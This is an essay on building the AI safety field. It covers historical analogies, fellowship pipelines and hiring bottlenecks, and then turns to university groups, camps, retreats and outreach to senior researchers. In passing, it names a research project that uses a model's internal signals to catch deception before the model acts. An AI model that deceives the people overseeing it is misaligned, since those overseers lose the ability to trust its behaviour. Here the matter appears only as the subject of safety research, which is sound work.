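Established scientists shut out cryonics, but this has not happened to AI safety so far. Safety papers could hardly have multiplied at the leading conferences if machine learning researchers were rejecting the subject. Nanotechnology is a more relevant warning, because large sums are arriving in AI safety and established researchers have good reason to describe what they already do as safety.

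Rockefeller's trustees worried about the same thing. In 1934 Raymond Fosdick, who later became the foundation's president, warned that if the foundation announced an interest in any subject, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. Kohler recounts that Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, complained that some of Weaver's projects seemed framed to fit the foundation's scheme. As Coefficient Giving's AI budget grows, its grantmakers should expect applicants to shape projects to fit their interests too.

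A more serious problem for the analogy is that earlier fields took decades to develop, and people who expect advanced AI soon can't wait that long. The laureates Weaver funded won their prizes an average of 19 years after their grants. Law and economics took about four decades to spread from a few Chicago professors to the mainstream. The term "molecular biology" was 37 years old when biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

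Bioethics developed faster. Muehlhauser estimates that its early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, largely on research centres and their staff. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

Bioethics gained influence quickly because American doctors' organizations had stopped acting as authorities on ethics. Robert Baker argues in *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser quotes at length, that the American Medical Association had refused since 1903 to make authoritative statements on ethics. When scandals and new technologies forced courts and government commissions to look for experts, they turned to bioethicists. European medical societies faced the same technologies but had kept their authority, and European bioethicists remained minor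 figures.

AI safety had a similar opening when the new government AI offices needed staff. But unlike American doctors, who left the subject to others, the companies that build AI employ their own safety researchers and have their own views on regulation, so the situation looks more like Europe's.

The role of companies also weakens the comparison. When industry began to pay for molecular biology, Weaver could treat that as success and plan the foundation's exit. A biologist who left for a drug company was not undoing the foundation's work. But an AI safety trainee who joins a frontier lab might set back the program's aims if the job turns out to be capabilities research. The number of people trained is therefore a less reliable sign of success for MATS than it was for Weaver.

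Weaver's approach to nutrition is still useful for AI safety. Philanthropists get more for their money where industry isn't already paying, so they have reason to let companies fund safety research that also improves their products. The early conservative law firms are a warning to any safety organization that depends on AI companies for its income.

It is also harder to tell whether AI safety is succeeding. Olin wanted to spread a set of ideas, so the number of law schools teaching them was a fair measure of progress. AI safety aims to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway, so the absence of one would prove little. Teles found that conservative donors handled vague, long-term goals by staying close to the people they funded and relying on their own judgment instead of formal metrics. That served them well, but they could also see when something was wrong because their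 lawyers regularly lost in court. AI safety funders who copy this approach will get less feedback of this kind.

### The fields nobody wrote about

Survivorship bias is a further reason to be wary of "often works". Muehlhauser found his candidates partly in the *Almanac of American Philanthropy* and in a collection of cases linked from a post called "Philanthropy's Success Stories", and he favoured fields with helpful histories. Fields that fail early rarely get written histories. Six of the eight fields he wrote up grew large, and even cryonics and nanotechnology lasted long enough to have books written about them. A funder therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of attempts succeed.

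Adding a few famous failures would not fix the bias toward successes, because nobody knows how many obscure failures are missing. Comparisons within a single case are more informative because they show how similar efforts fared under different conditions. European bioethics offers one such comparison, and the two generations of conservative law firms offer another.

Biophysics, the field that Weaver declined to build, is the most awkward case for field-builders. It had almost none of the usual departments, societies or endowed chairs, and it did not become a proper discipline until well into the 1950s. Yet Kay finds that its instruments and techniques did a great deal to transform biology, and uses it to challenge the view that institutions determine how a science develops. Anyone judging biophysics by its headcount in 1940 would have missed most of its influence, and counting staff at AI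 safety organizations may lead to the same mistake.

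## Designing the path from first contact to a job

Newcomers to AI safety want to know whether a course or fellowship leads to a job. Field-builders usually plan the route as a funnel, with fewer people at each successive stage.

The funnel model comes from sales. Around 1900, American advertising writers described customers as moving from attention through interest and desire to a purchase, and salesmen later drew these stages as a funnel. In the late 2010s, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism (EA) groups, described its own community as a funnel, with a large audience at the wide end and a small committed core at the narrow end. Organizers who moved from EA into AI safety kept the model.

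### How a planner uses the funnel

A planner calculates the conversion rate for each stage by dividing the number of people who reach it by the number at the stage before. The rate doesn't show why the others dropped out. Some lose interest, which a better course might prevent. Others are keen and capable but find that the next programme is full, so improving the course wouldn't help them.

This matters because at some stages a share of the people who arrive move on to the next, while other stages have a fixed number of places. The table shows a hypothetical funnel with both kinds of stage, using invented figures.

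| Stage | Rule | Starting case | Twice the course starters | Twice the fellowship places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an introductory course | | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Finish it | 70% | 700 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Complete a part-time research project | 20% | 140 | 280 | 140 |
| Reach the standard for a full-time fellowship | 50% | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| Get a fellowship | 20 places, or 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
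| Are employable afterwards | 60% | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Get a job | 15 vacancies | 12 | 12 | 15 |

Doubling the number of course starters adds no hires. It only raises the number of qualified people the fellowship turns away, from 50 to 120. Doubling the fellowship places adds three hires, and then the 15 vacancies become the limit.

The lowest conversion rate is a poor guide to where the bottleneck is. In the starting case, only 20% of those who finish the course complete a research project, while 29% of qualified applicants get a fellowship. A planner who relied on these percentages would try to raise the project completion rate first, which would have no benefit.

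Extra applicants help a little, because the fellowship can choose better people from a larger pool. If that raised the share of fellows who are employable from 60% to 70%, there would be 14 hires instead of 12, a small gain from a thousand more students.

### The usual route into research

In 2026 the standard advice to aspiring technical researchers is to first take a BlueDot course, then attend the ARENA programming bootcamp, do a part-time research project through SPAR, join MATS, and finally apply for a junior post. Most of the figures below come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory updated in November.

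| Step | What people learn | Time | Money | Getting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | The main arguments and research areas | About a week per course, taken intensively | Free | Fairly easy |
| ARENA | Building and examining language models in code | 4–5 weeks in London | Travel, housing and meals covered | Needs Python and basic university maths |
| SPAR | Research on a mentor's project | About 3 months, part-time and online | Unpaid | About 20% |
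| MATS | Full-time research with a mentor | 12 weeks in Berkeley or London | $1,250 a week, with housing support | About 5% |
| Junior post | Research as a job | Permanent or fixed-term | Salary | Research output and references |

SPAR accepted 20% of people who applied to several projects in autumn 2025, and MATS accepted 5% of its 2,368 applicants for summer 2026. For the Anthropic Fellows Program, cleverhack cites an even lower acceptance rate of about 1.6%.

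Few people need every step. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so anyone can work through it at home, and a machine learning researcher with several publications can reasonably start by applying to MATS or for a job. SPAR's projects are unpaid, but they are part-time, so people can do them alongside paid work. MATS is full-time for twelve weeks. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $24,000 of computing, and housing, food and staff add to the program's cost.

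The later steps involve less teaching than the table suggests. According to anecdotal reports, the typical person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something comparable. As early as 2023, MATS described its median participant as a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, and only 10% of participants were undergraduates. So much of what MATS provides is probably a mentor, contacts and a credential that employers recognize. Those are useful, but beginners who expect MATS to turn them into researchers have misunderstood who it selects.

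Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) surveys what these fellows research. Garg collected the projects and mentors listed by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the London fellowship Pivotal, and tagged each by theme. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth doing, and singles out mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a model compute, which is also a leading topic at the big conferences.

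SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026. One uses a model's internal signals to catch deception before the model acts, and another studies how other industries are regulated to learn how to screen synthetic DNA orders. But mentors propose the projects, so fellows mostly learn to do what current researchers already do. A list of projects is also weak evidence of which skills employers will pay for.

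### What employers say they lack

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews in early 2024, in which MATS asked senior people in the field about their hiring needs. MATS identified three types of talent. Iterators run experiments, amplifiers manage others, and connectors turn ideas about AI risk into new research agendas.

According to MATS, safety teams at the frontier labs and technical organizations with fewer than ten staff most wanted iterators, while organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. MATS also found connectors the hardest to develop, because they need years of study and debate, while iterators and amplifiers can learn much of what they need on the job.

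These results suggest that a pipeline built to produce iterators made sense in 2024, but also why it might make less sense now. Many organizations have grown since then, and while a group of six researchers can organize itself, a group of twenty needs managers. About 18 months later, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers offered the easiest gains in field-building. MATS did another 23 interviews in late 2025 and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The same is true of the 2024 work, which rests on anonymous interviews and doesn't report how many vacancies organizations had failed to fill.

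Chris Clay argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) that almost every entry programme is for researchers, even though most people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career. After finishing Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, Clay expected the next step to be fairly easy but got stuck for six months.

One person's bad half-year is weak evidence, but the number of places supports the complaint. Kairos and Constellation staff estimated in April that about 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, and seven non-research programmes about 300. The research figure includes policy research and partly extrapolates from data that end in late 2024. It also mixes part-time online projects with full-time fellowships, and someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn may be counted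 twice. These problems are far too small to explain a sevenfold gap. If anything, 300 is too high, because it includes Kairos's own fellowship for university organizers, most of whom want to become researchers.

After speaking to about 30 senior leaders over six months, the same staff argued that the field's biggest shortage is now of generalists, people who run programmes, organizations or projects and don't mainly do research. They said an advert for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the basic requirements.

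The evidence for such a striking difference is anecdotal. They did not name the employers or publish figures for any hiring round, and they made the argument while announcing a new programme for generalists. Their claim is, however, consistent with 80,000 Hours' report that IAPS had difficulty hiring someone to help run its fellowship.

The shortage also depends on what employers require. The Kairos and Constellation staff counted applicants as qualified only if they were competent, strongly committed to the mission and already knowledgeable about AI safety. Several experienced managers objected to the last requirement. One, who does this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects, said that a good programme manager can learn a new field well enough in two or three weeks, but management skills are much harder to teach. Some employers in AI safety agree that an experienced professional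 needs only weeks to learn the field.

A Kairos staff member replied that programme managers in small organizations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers often make the wrong ones. In his experience, newcomers can take months to acquire enough context, and some never do. He accepted that larger organizations can use outsiders in more specialized roles. Neither side disputes that accountants and lawyers can do their jobs without knowing the field.

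Both claims could be right for different jobs. Somebody needs to recognize promising research to decide which fellows to admit, but not to organize their visas and housing. A small organization that gives both tasks to one person will struggle to fill the job, and splitting it might be quicker than training a new kind of applicant. Employers could settle much of this by hiring more experienced outsiders and recording how they do. Many now fill such jobs through personal contacts, so outsiders seldom get the chance.

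### Building a route for generalists

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from mid-June to late August 2026 and paid residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first weeks developing proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists, rather than joining a mentor's research project. The organizers wanted most residents who were looking for work to have a full-time job within a year, so nobody will know whether they succeeded until the summer of 2027.

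Twenty-seven people took part in the residency. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects, which include a shared directory of job candidates and work as chiefs of staff at new organizations. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton set up the Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. According to cleverhack, by November the residency had also produced a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, called M3, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

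This is a good deal of visible output for a first attempt, and it gives employers something to judge, which aspiring generalists have lacked. But 27 is very small compared with 2,000, and several of the projects are ways of bringing more people into the field, so their value depends on what those people go on to do.

Kairos clearly intends to continue. It has raised $50 million and taken over another series of introductory workshops, and in September it advertised on the EA *Opportunities Board* for someone to lead future rounds of the residency, at a salary of $140,000.

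Founders can add jobs as well as fill them. In the hypothetical funnel, a founder who created five jobs would add five hires in the last column, where 24 employable people compete for 15 vacancies. In the starting case, the same founder would add no hires, because three vacancies are already going unfilled. Kidd's argument that the field undervalues founders is therefore stronger if the field lacks jobs than if it lacks good candidates.

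Starting a programme for founders can take only days. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco that got five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. By the fifth day it had 30 participants and was turning people away. So there are people who want to found organizations, and money to help them try. But five days is little time to judge whether they should, and the organizer found recruiting and vetting them the hardest part.

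### What the funnel leaves out

A funnel counts only the people who enter at the top, so it misses many useful people who enter elsewhere. The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until late November, is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers, and does not require a background in machine learning (Anthropic, 2026). It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months. MATS also has a residency for experienced researchers, including people from neighbouring fields, and gives more weight to the quality of their work than to formal credentials.

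People who enter this way don't appear in BlueDot's or SPAR's figures. A planner who works only from those figures will overestimate how much the field depends on introductory courses and may neglect the people who could contribute soonest.

The model also treats fellowship places as something a funder can buy, but each place needs a mentor, and mentors are usually researchers whose time is already scarce. If a mentor gives fellows a day a week for twelve weeks, the field loses twelve days of an experienced researcher's work in the hope of getting more back later. Kidd's figures cast some doubt on the usual claim that mentors are the bottleneck, since mentor applications to MATS have been growing faster than fellow applications. Perhaps many of the people applying to mentor aren't good enough, or perhaps MATS lacks the staff and offices to use them. A funder would need to know which before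 paying for expansion.

There are probably fewer new safety jobs than fellowship places. If the field grows by 40% in a year from McAleese's 2025 total, it will add about 440 posts, or roughly one for every five fellowship places this year. If the field is twice as large as McAleese thought, the same growth would add one for every two or three. The comparison is crude, because people leave jobs, some fellows take several fellowships and others go back to a degree. Even so, there is little chance that most of this year's fellows will find a new safety post within a year.

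In 2023, critics were already accusing training programmes of producing more researchers than there were jobs. MATS replied that new organizations and funders would appear, and that some alumni were creating jobs, as three had done by starting teams or organizations. It also counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for a later safety job. New organizations and funders did appear, as the growth in funding shows. But fellowships have also grown a great deal, and such a broad definition of success makes it hard to judge any programme a failure.

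Extensions can hide the problem for a while. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. That may well mean their research was going well enough to be worth continuing. It also postpones the moment when they have to find an employer, so a planner shouldn't count an extension as a job. (Where alumni end up is a separate question, and the programmes' own figures need some care.)

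Most applicants never get that far. Even a person with a 5% chance at each of six fellowships has a 74% chance of six rejections if the decisions are independent. Selectors look for similar things, so the decisions are probably correlated, which makes six rejections even more likely. Garg, who compiled the survey of projects, had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety for some months, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is by one of the competing applicants, a student who had started research in the first year of university, worked on attacking AI systems at an insurance company, and written a first-author conference paper on another subject.

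All this takes applicants' time, which funnel data leave out. If each of the 2,368 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent ten hours on the application, they spent nearly twelve working years in total, about eleven of them on applications that failed. Applicants learn something from some of that work, particularly when it includes a research task. But a capable person who hears only "no" may reasonably conclude that the field doesn't need them, even if they were the best candidate for a job nobody had told them about.

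Programmes can reduce this waste with little effort. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships in a grid by how ready an applicant needs to be and by whether the work is technical research, policy or generalist. The placements are rough, and the author used an AI model to help find the programmes. A fellowship could still send a similar grid with each rejection, along with an honest indication of how close the applicant came. Publishing acceptance rates and the usual background of successful applicants would help people decide whether to apply.

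## Recruiting students through university groups, camps and retreats

Student groups reach people before they settle on a career. Respondents to Bergal's 2023 survey named these groups more often than any other influence. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which summarizes the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, counts about 70 AI safety groups worldwide, up from almost none a few years earlier.

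### A year in a university group

Harvard's group is one of the largest. It grew out of a semester in which students handed out books on existential risk and hosted weekly dinners. In spring 2022 an organizer emailed people who had seemed interested in AI safety, and nearly all joined, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*. The group had about 15 active members after three months. The Harvard Crimson counted 35 in March 2023, and the group, now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has since reported around 95.

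University groups begin the academic year with publicity. In autumn 2022, the Harvard group and its counterpart, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), advertised on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also asked well-connected students to message their friends. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports success in presenting alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and only secondarily as a moral cause. More than 230 people applied for the introductory reading group.

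About 130 people enrolled and met weekly in 13 small groups. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done AI safety research, and most were doctoral students. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes the current Harvard version, which lasts eight weeks and includes a two-hour meeting and a free meal each week. It usually gets over a hundred applicants a semester and accepts around half.

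Harvard's participants did the reading during the meeting, because students often skip it at home. The organizers think this improved both comprehension and discussion, and organizers from other groups backed the practice by nine votes to two in an informal poll. But it doesn't clearly stop people from leaving, since only about 60 of the 130 participants (46%) were still attending by the end of the autumn. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, whose students had to read in their own time, kept about half of its technical participants and 85% of its policy participants in 2025–26. The comparison is rough, partly because attrition in 2022 was much worse at MIT, where the programme started late and had no office. The order of the material may matter more. Many of the Harvard and MIT participants liked the interpretability sessions best, but those came in weeks seven and eight, after many others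 had left.

People who finish the course can apply to join AISST, which sets what it calls a high bar and expects members to stay involved. Members get an office that is open day and night, weekly discussions of new research, talks by visiting researchers, and an invitation to a weekend workshop in the woods each semester. Organizers at other groups also favour selective membership, and all those polled agreed that groups should remove inactive members.

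Georgia Tech's organizers advise organizers to spend most of their time on a few promising people, and they think groups neglect one-to-one conversations more than any other tool. They hold about four of these conversations a week with newcomers. One organizer had dinner with a student named Parv and within about a week recruited him to help run the group. Parv later did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

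The next step is to refer members to programmes elsewhere, which most organizers think works better than running research projects themselves. The Harvard and MIT groups matched 20 students with research mentors in 2022, but the programme started in late October and most did little research. Georgia Tech's group set up six projects and expects two to produce something publishable. It had much more success with referrals. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in 2025–26, though the group describes that as an outlier year. Referral can be as simple as reminding members to apply. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in the Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things".

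Harvard's model takes a lot of time and money. In autumn 2022, more than a dozen organizers each gave the two groups over ten hours a week, and several worked on them almost full time. Harvard Magazine (2024) reported that a donor was paying for the office and operations of a student organization that was not yet officially recognized. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a later grant of $1.17 million towards the operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. Smaller groups can also produce results. The founders of one at the University of British Columbia say in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that about 50 people took part in its first year, and that at least four people now work on AI safety because of it.

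### Why groups collapse

Even successful university groups lose their leaders to graduation every few years. 80,000 Hours warns that these groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers", and such organizers are hard to find.

*Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* describes how a group at Oxford struggled to find a leader. The group had aimed to attract technical students who were interested in research. When it needed a new leader, it had plenty of clever members who thought research was more interesting and had higher status than organizing, but few good organizers. The author, already busy and stressed, took over because they felt nobody else would. The group tried to serve philosophers, economists and engineers at once. Other members happily ran projects they cared about, while the leader was left with posters, room bookings and attendance lists. The handover a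 year later went well, which the author attributes to luck.

A group's best organizers are often also its best recruits, which makes them hard to keep as organizers. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* says that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been those of the organizers, and advises anyone doing impactful research full time not to give it up for more organizing. That is reasonable advice for individuals, but a group will have trouble surviving if all its leaders follow it.

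*Student Groups Should Prioritize Succession Planning* recommends starting the handover early, so that leaders are advisors by their last semester and still around to help. It also warns that the person most excited to lead may not be the best choice. Georgia Tech's group gives prospective organizers a two-week trial to see whether they answer messages and finish tasks, then pairs each new organizer with an experienced one.

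Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship supports organizers for a semester. According to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group gets $500 at first, then money for meals, rooms and other expenses under a budget the organizers draft with a mentor. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. The mentors have typically run a group for at least a year. According to *Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos asks them to hold three weekly one-hour calls and then meet less often. Fellows also get workshops, introductions to other organizers and a library of practical guides. Experienced organizers who only need money can apply for a grant without the mentoring.

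Kairos took over most of this funding from Open Philanthropy in 2025, and it was recruiting mentors again for autumn 2026. Pathfinder should help with inexperience and lack of money, but it can do less about the shortage of people who want to organize.

In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. They think many of the others have capable potential founders who don't know that support is available, or are put off by the time involved and the prospect of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. With funding from Kairos, they now search social media and personal networks for such students, help them find co-founders and build a website, and then direct them to Pathfinder. Their theory is plausible, but students who are talked into founding a group may be more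 likely to drop it than those who came up with the idea themselves.

### Camps, workshops and bootcamps

Other programmes take people away from their ordinary lives for a few days or weeks. Most have been free to attend, and several no longer exist.

| Programme | Aimed at | Format | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Teenagers who excel at maths and science | 11-day camp in the US | Yes |
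| ESPR | Students aged 16–19 | 10-day camp in England | Yes |
| AIRCS | Programmers and mathematicians | Workshop of 4–5 days | No, ended in 2020 |
| MLAB | Strong programmers | 3-week bootcamp in Berkeley | No, ran twice in 2022 |
| Icecone | Promising newcomers | Workshop in Berkeley | No, ran in 2022 |
| Impact Generator | Promising newcomers | Small workshops in the Bay Area | No, ran in 2022 |
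| AI Safety Camp | People who want to try research | About 3 months, part-time and online | Yes |

The oldest is the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, or SPARC, which has run every year since 2012. "Rationality" here means habits of thought that help people form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. About 30 students take classes in estimation, causal inference, AI and more conventional mathematics. A former trader teaches the class on markets, and people who have worked at MATS and BlueDot teach AI safety. Students also run their own projects, and past students have built a zip line to deliver food between buildings and what SPARC describes as the world's largest origami dragon. A camp costs $100,000 to $150,000, or about $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Trading firms and their staff have been the main sponsors, but SPARC would like other donors too.

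According to a former student's post, *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, people around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, started SPARC to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism. The camp's aims have since broadened.

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began in 2016 as an offshoot of SPARC. It takes about 30 students and a dozen staff to a country mansion in Somerset, where they study subjects such as game theory, cryptography and judgment under uncertainty, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. A grant from Carina Initiatives covers tuition, food and lodging. FABRIC, the Czech nonprofit that runs ESPR, also offers PAIR, a more technical camp about AI and reasoning for people aged 16 to 21. It invited applications to both camps for summer 2026 in *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*. Neel Nanda attended ESPR at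 17 or 18 and lists it among the main influences on his career. He learned ideas about ambition and clear thinking there, and made friends in the community.

The workshops for adults dealt more directly with AI risk. From 2018, CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). The workshops lasted four or five days and combined CFAR's reasoning exercises with discussions of when advanced AI might arrive and what the technical problems were. MIRI interviewed applicants and used the workshops to find people to hire. The workshops stopped when the pandemic began.

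Redwood's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, was for people who could already program well. A few dozen participants spent three weeks working in pairs on exercises such as building a language model from scratch, with help from teaching assistants. Redwood paid for travel and housing. MLAB ended after two rounds, but ARENA, now the standard bootcamp, grew out of its curriculum.

This kind of teaching seems to need an intensive format. Georgia Tech tried a lighter version, in which students worked through ARENA-style material in groups and received mentoring only on request. Two of the roughly 40 participants still work with the group. Georgia Tech now runs self-contained workshops of two to three hours instead.

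AI Safety Camp has moved entirely online, in the opposite direction from the bootcamps. The first camp, in 2018, brought research teams to Gran Canaria for about ten days after weeks of online preparation. Now people propose projects in the autumn, the organizers choose among them, and applicants seek a place on a particular project. Small teams then work part-time from January to April. This format is closer to SPAR than to a retreat, and it saves the cost of flights and accommodation.

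Icecone and Impact Generator were invitation-only events for people who had shown some interest but not yet committed. Neither lasted beyond 2022, but people repeatedly mention both when describing their careers.

### Why a few days might change a career

Most of those stories come from testimonials that Bergal cherry-picked for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. They include nobody who attended a retreat and then went into an unrelated career such as banking. They therefore help explain how an event can change someone's career, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

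Several attendees say that these events introduced them to people whose work they would otherwise only have read. Ryan Kidd flew from Australia to Icecone, where he met Shlegeris, future colleagues, and Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both then at Open Philanthropy. He says the event connected him with the field's top experts and funders and gave him the confidence to expand MATS. At Impact Generator, Rachel Weinberg met an organizer of a futurism conference that she later helped run. That experience inspired her to start The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI.

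Other participants matter too. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably needed to be around smart people planning careers in AI safety before he could seriously consider one. Trevor Levin, a Harvard organizer writing as tlevin (2022), argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* that high-achieving students choose careers largely according to who they think they are, and that classrooms train them to discuss ideas without acting on them. A student who already thinks of herself as a future diplomat may accept every argument about AI risk and still apply to the foreign service. Spending a weekend with people who are changing their plans makes it easier for her to imagine changing hers.

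People can also take an invitation as evidence that someone thinks they are worth the trouble. Aric Floyd, who now hosts videos about AI risk, called the resources that Icecone spent on each attendee "kind of absurd". He took the expense as a sign that it was worth it for him, specifically, to think about the subject, and came away wanting to do something about AI with his life. Marius Hobbhahn says his first grant had a similar effect, because it meant somebody thought he was good enough to bet money on.

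Finally, unlike books, events can offer people something definite to do next, such as a job. Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, and had found other people at Harvard working on AI safety. At Impact Generator, a guest offered him a teaching job at MLAB that started in three weeks. He had expected to spend three days in the Bay Area and stayed for six weeks.

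Bergal speculates that people often follow AI safety online abstractly, and that meeting others at a similar career stage makes them see changing careers as a real possibility. If so, an event doesn't need to be brilliant to work, and Bergal reports that many effective events weren't brilliant.

### Reasons for doubt

Nearly everyone in the testimonials was interested before the event. Kaufman, for example, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening. Georgia Tech's organizers say that almost all of their members who have completed competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in the field, showed an interest early on. Some of these people would surely have entered the field without a retreat.

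Given this objection, retreats probably have a smaller effect, but still some, because they seem to work best on people who are already partly persuaded. *We Ran the First West Coast EA Retreat* concludes that courses, reading and one-to-one conversations serve newcomers better. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former organizer recalls a retreat for students who had just finished an introductory course or were still taking it. The students got on well, but the organizer persuaded none of them to take effective altruism seriously.

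Levin guessed in 2022 that 5 to 10% of retreat attendees make a major change in their priorities. One Harvard retreat had about 32 attendees and took roughly 10 to 12 hours to organize, so by that guess it would have produced two or three such changes for a few hours of organizing each. Efficiency that high is a reason to doubt the estimate, which leaves out money and the attendees' time. Levin also had little confidence in the guess. One reader replied that retreats had given them many connections but hadn't made them noticeably more motivated or ambitious. In August 2023 Levin withdrew most of the post, partly because retreats were more costly than they had seemed.

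Students' enthusiasm may also fade. The organizers of the Harvard and MIT retreats in autumn 2022 thought the retreats were unusually impactful, because several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue alignment or a related career. But the organizers wrote this before the semester ended, and what people say after an intense weekend may not reliably predict what they do a year later.

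*Are we cooked?*, a student's account of the Harvard and MIT workshop in March 2026, describes mixed effects. The student, from Carnegie Mellon, arrived doubting that AI would soon transform the world and distrusting AI companies. On the second day, talks and conversations ran from ten in the morning until five the next morning. The student left more inclined to believe that AI might soon automate research, and less sure that working at a frontier lab was wrong. Afterwards the student felt "alone" for a couple of days, as others who attend these workshops apparently do. The student still planned to go to graduate school, but had more doubts about how much good it would do. A questionnaire on the last afternoon would probably have recorded a large change, but it is much less clear whether the student's career will change.

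The events also depend on a few people. Shlegeris helped to run AIRCS, founded the lab that ran MLAB, was at Icecone when Kidd attended, and talked to Kaufman at a Harvard retreat. The speakers at the Harvard and MIT workshop change little from year to year. According to CAIAC, a student group that attended in April 2025, the speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Redwood, along with two professors from different universities. The Carnegie Mellon student heard from Anthropic, METR, Redwood and one of the same professors. If a handful of people stopped coming, the workshops would lose much of their value. Students may also mistake the views of a few organizations for those of the whole field.

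The hardest effect to measure is how many people these programmes put off. In autumn 2022, about 100 of the applicants to the Harvard and MIT reading groups never enrolled, and about 70 of those who did had stopped coming by the time the organizers wrote their account. Some were probably busy, but others may have decided that AI safety was not for them, and a survey of people who work in the field would not include them. 80,000 Hours admits that such people are hard to survey but thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It may be right, though it also says that the most capable people might be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

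### Retreats that teach

Levin withdrew the argument for retreats, objecting mainly to general-purpose bonding. The 2022 retreat had offered board games, hikes, a hot tub and one-to-one walks, and sessions on AI policy and forecasting. Levin now thinks an event should have a particular audience and a reason for bringing it together, such as introducing people interested in AI policy who have never spent time in Washington to people who work on it there. Levin would also call most such events workshops rather than retreats.

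At its weekends with the Harvard group, MAIA has had students build transformers, the type of model behind most modern chatbots, and replicate published papers. Students who try this learn something about whether the work suits them, which they wouldn't learn from an evening of socializing, and this is useful even if they find that it doesn't.

Cutting free time to make room for more lectures would probably be a mistake. Kaufman credits his job to a chat in a hot tub, and Nadeau got his chance from a conversation, not a talk. Those conversations were valuable because the other person worked in the field and could offer a way in. Levin originally advised having at least one professional for every ten attendees, even if they came for only a few hours, and keeping newcomers below half of the group. If an organizer can't find any professionals to come, a weekend of friends encouraging each other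 is likely to strengthen their conviction more than their knowledge, and a series of walks around campus would cost less.

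## Winning over established machine learning researchers

Students who join the field need supervisors. A professor who takes up AI safety can supervise several doctoral students at once, and often has a lab and computing resources. Professors also review papers, make hiring decisions and advise funders, so their opinions matter even if they never do safety research. A worry that began on internet forums is easier to take seriously when well-known scientists share it.

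### Why senior researchers rarely switch

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, from chats beside a poster to invited talks, that Hobbhahn had as a student in Germany before he started Apollo Research. Most were with doctoral students, who were usually curious. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depended on their existing research, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had watched earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. But he spoke to only a handful of professors, and some were intrigued. The senior people who took him seriously tended to expect that AI would transform the world soon.

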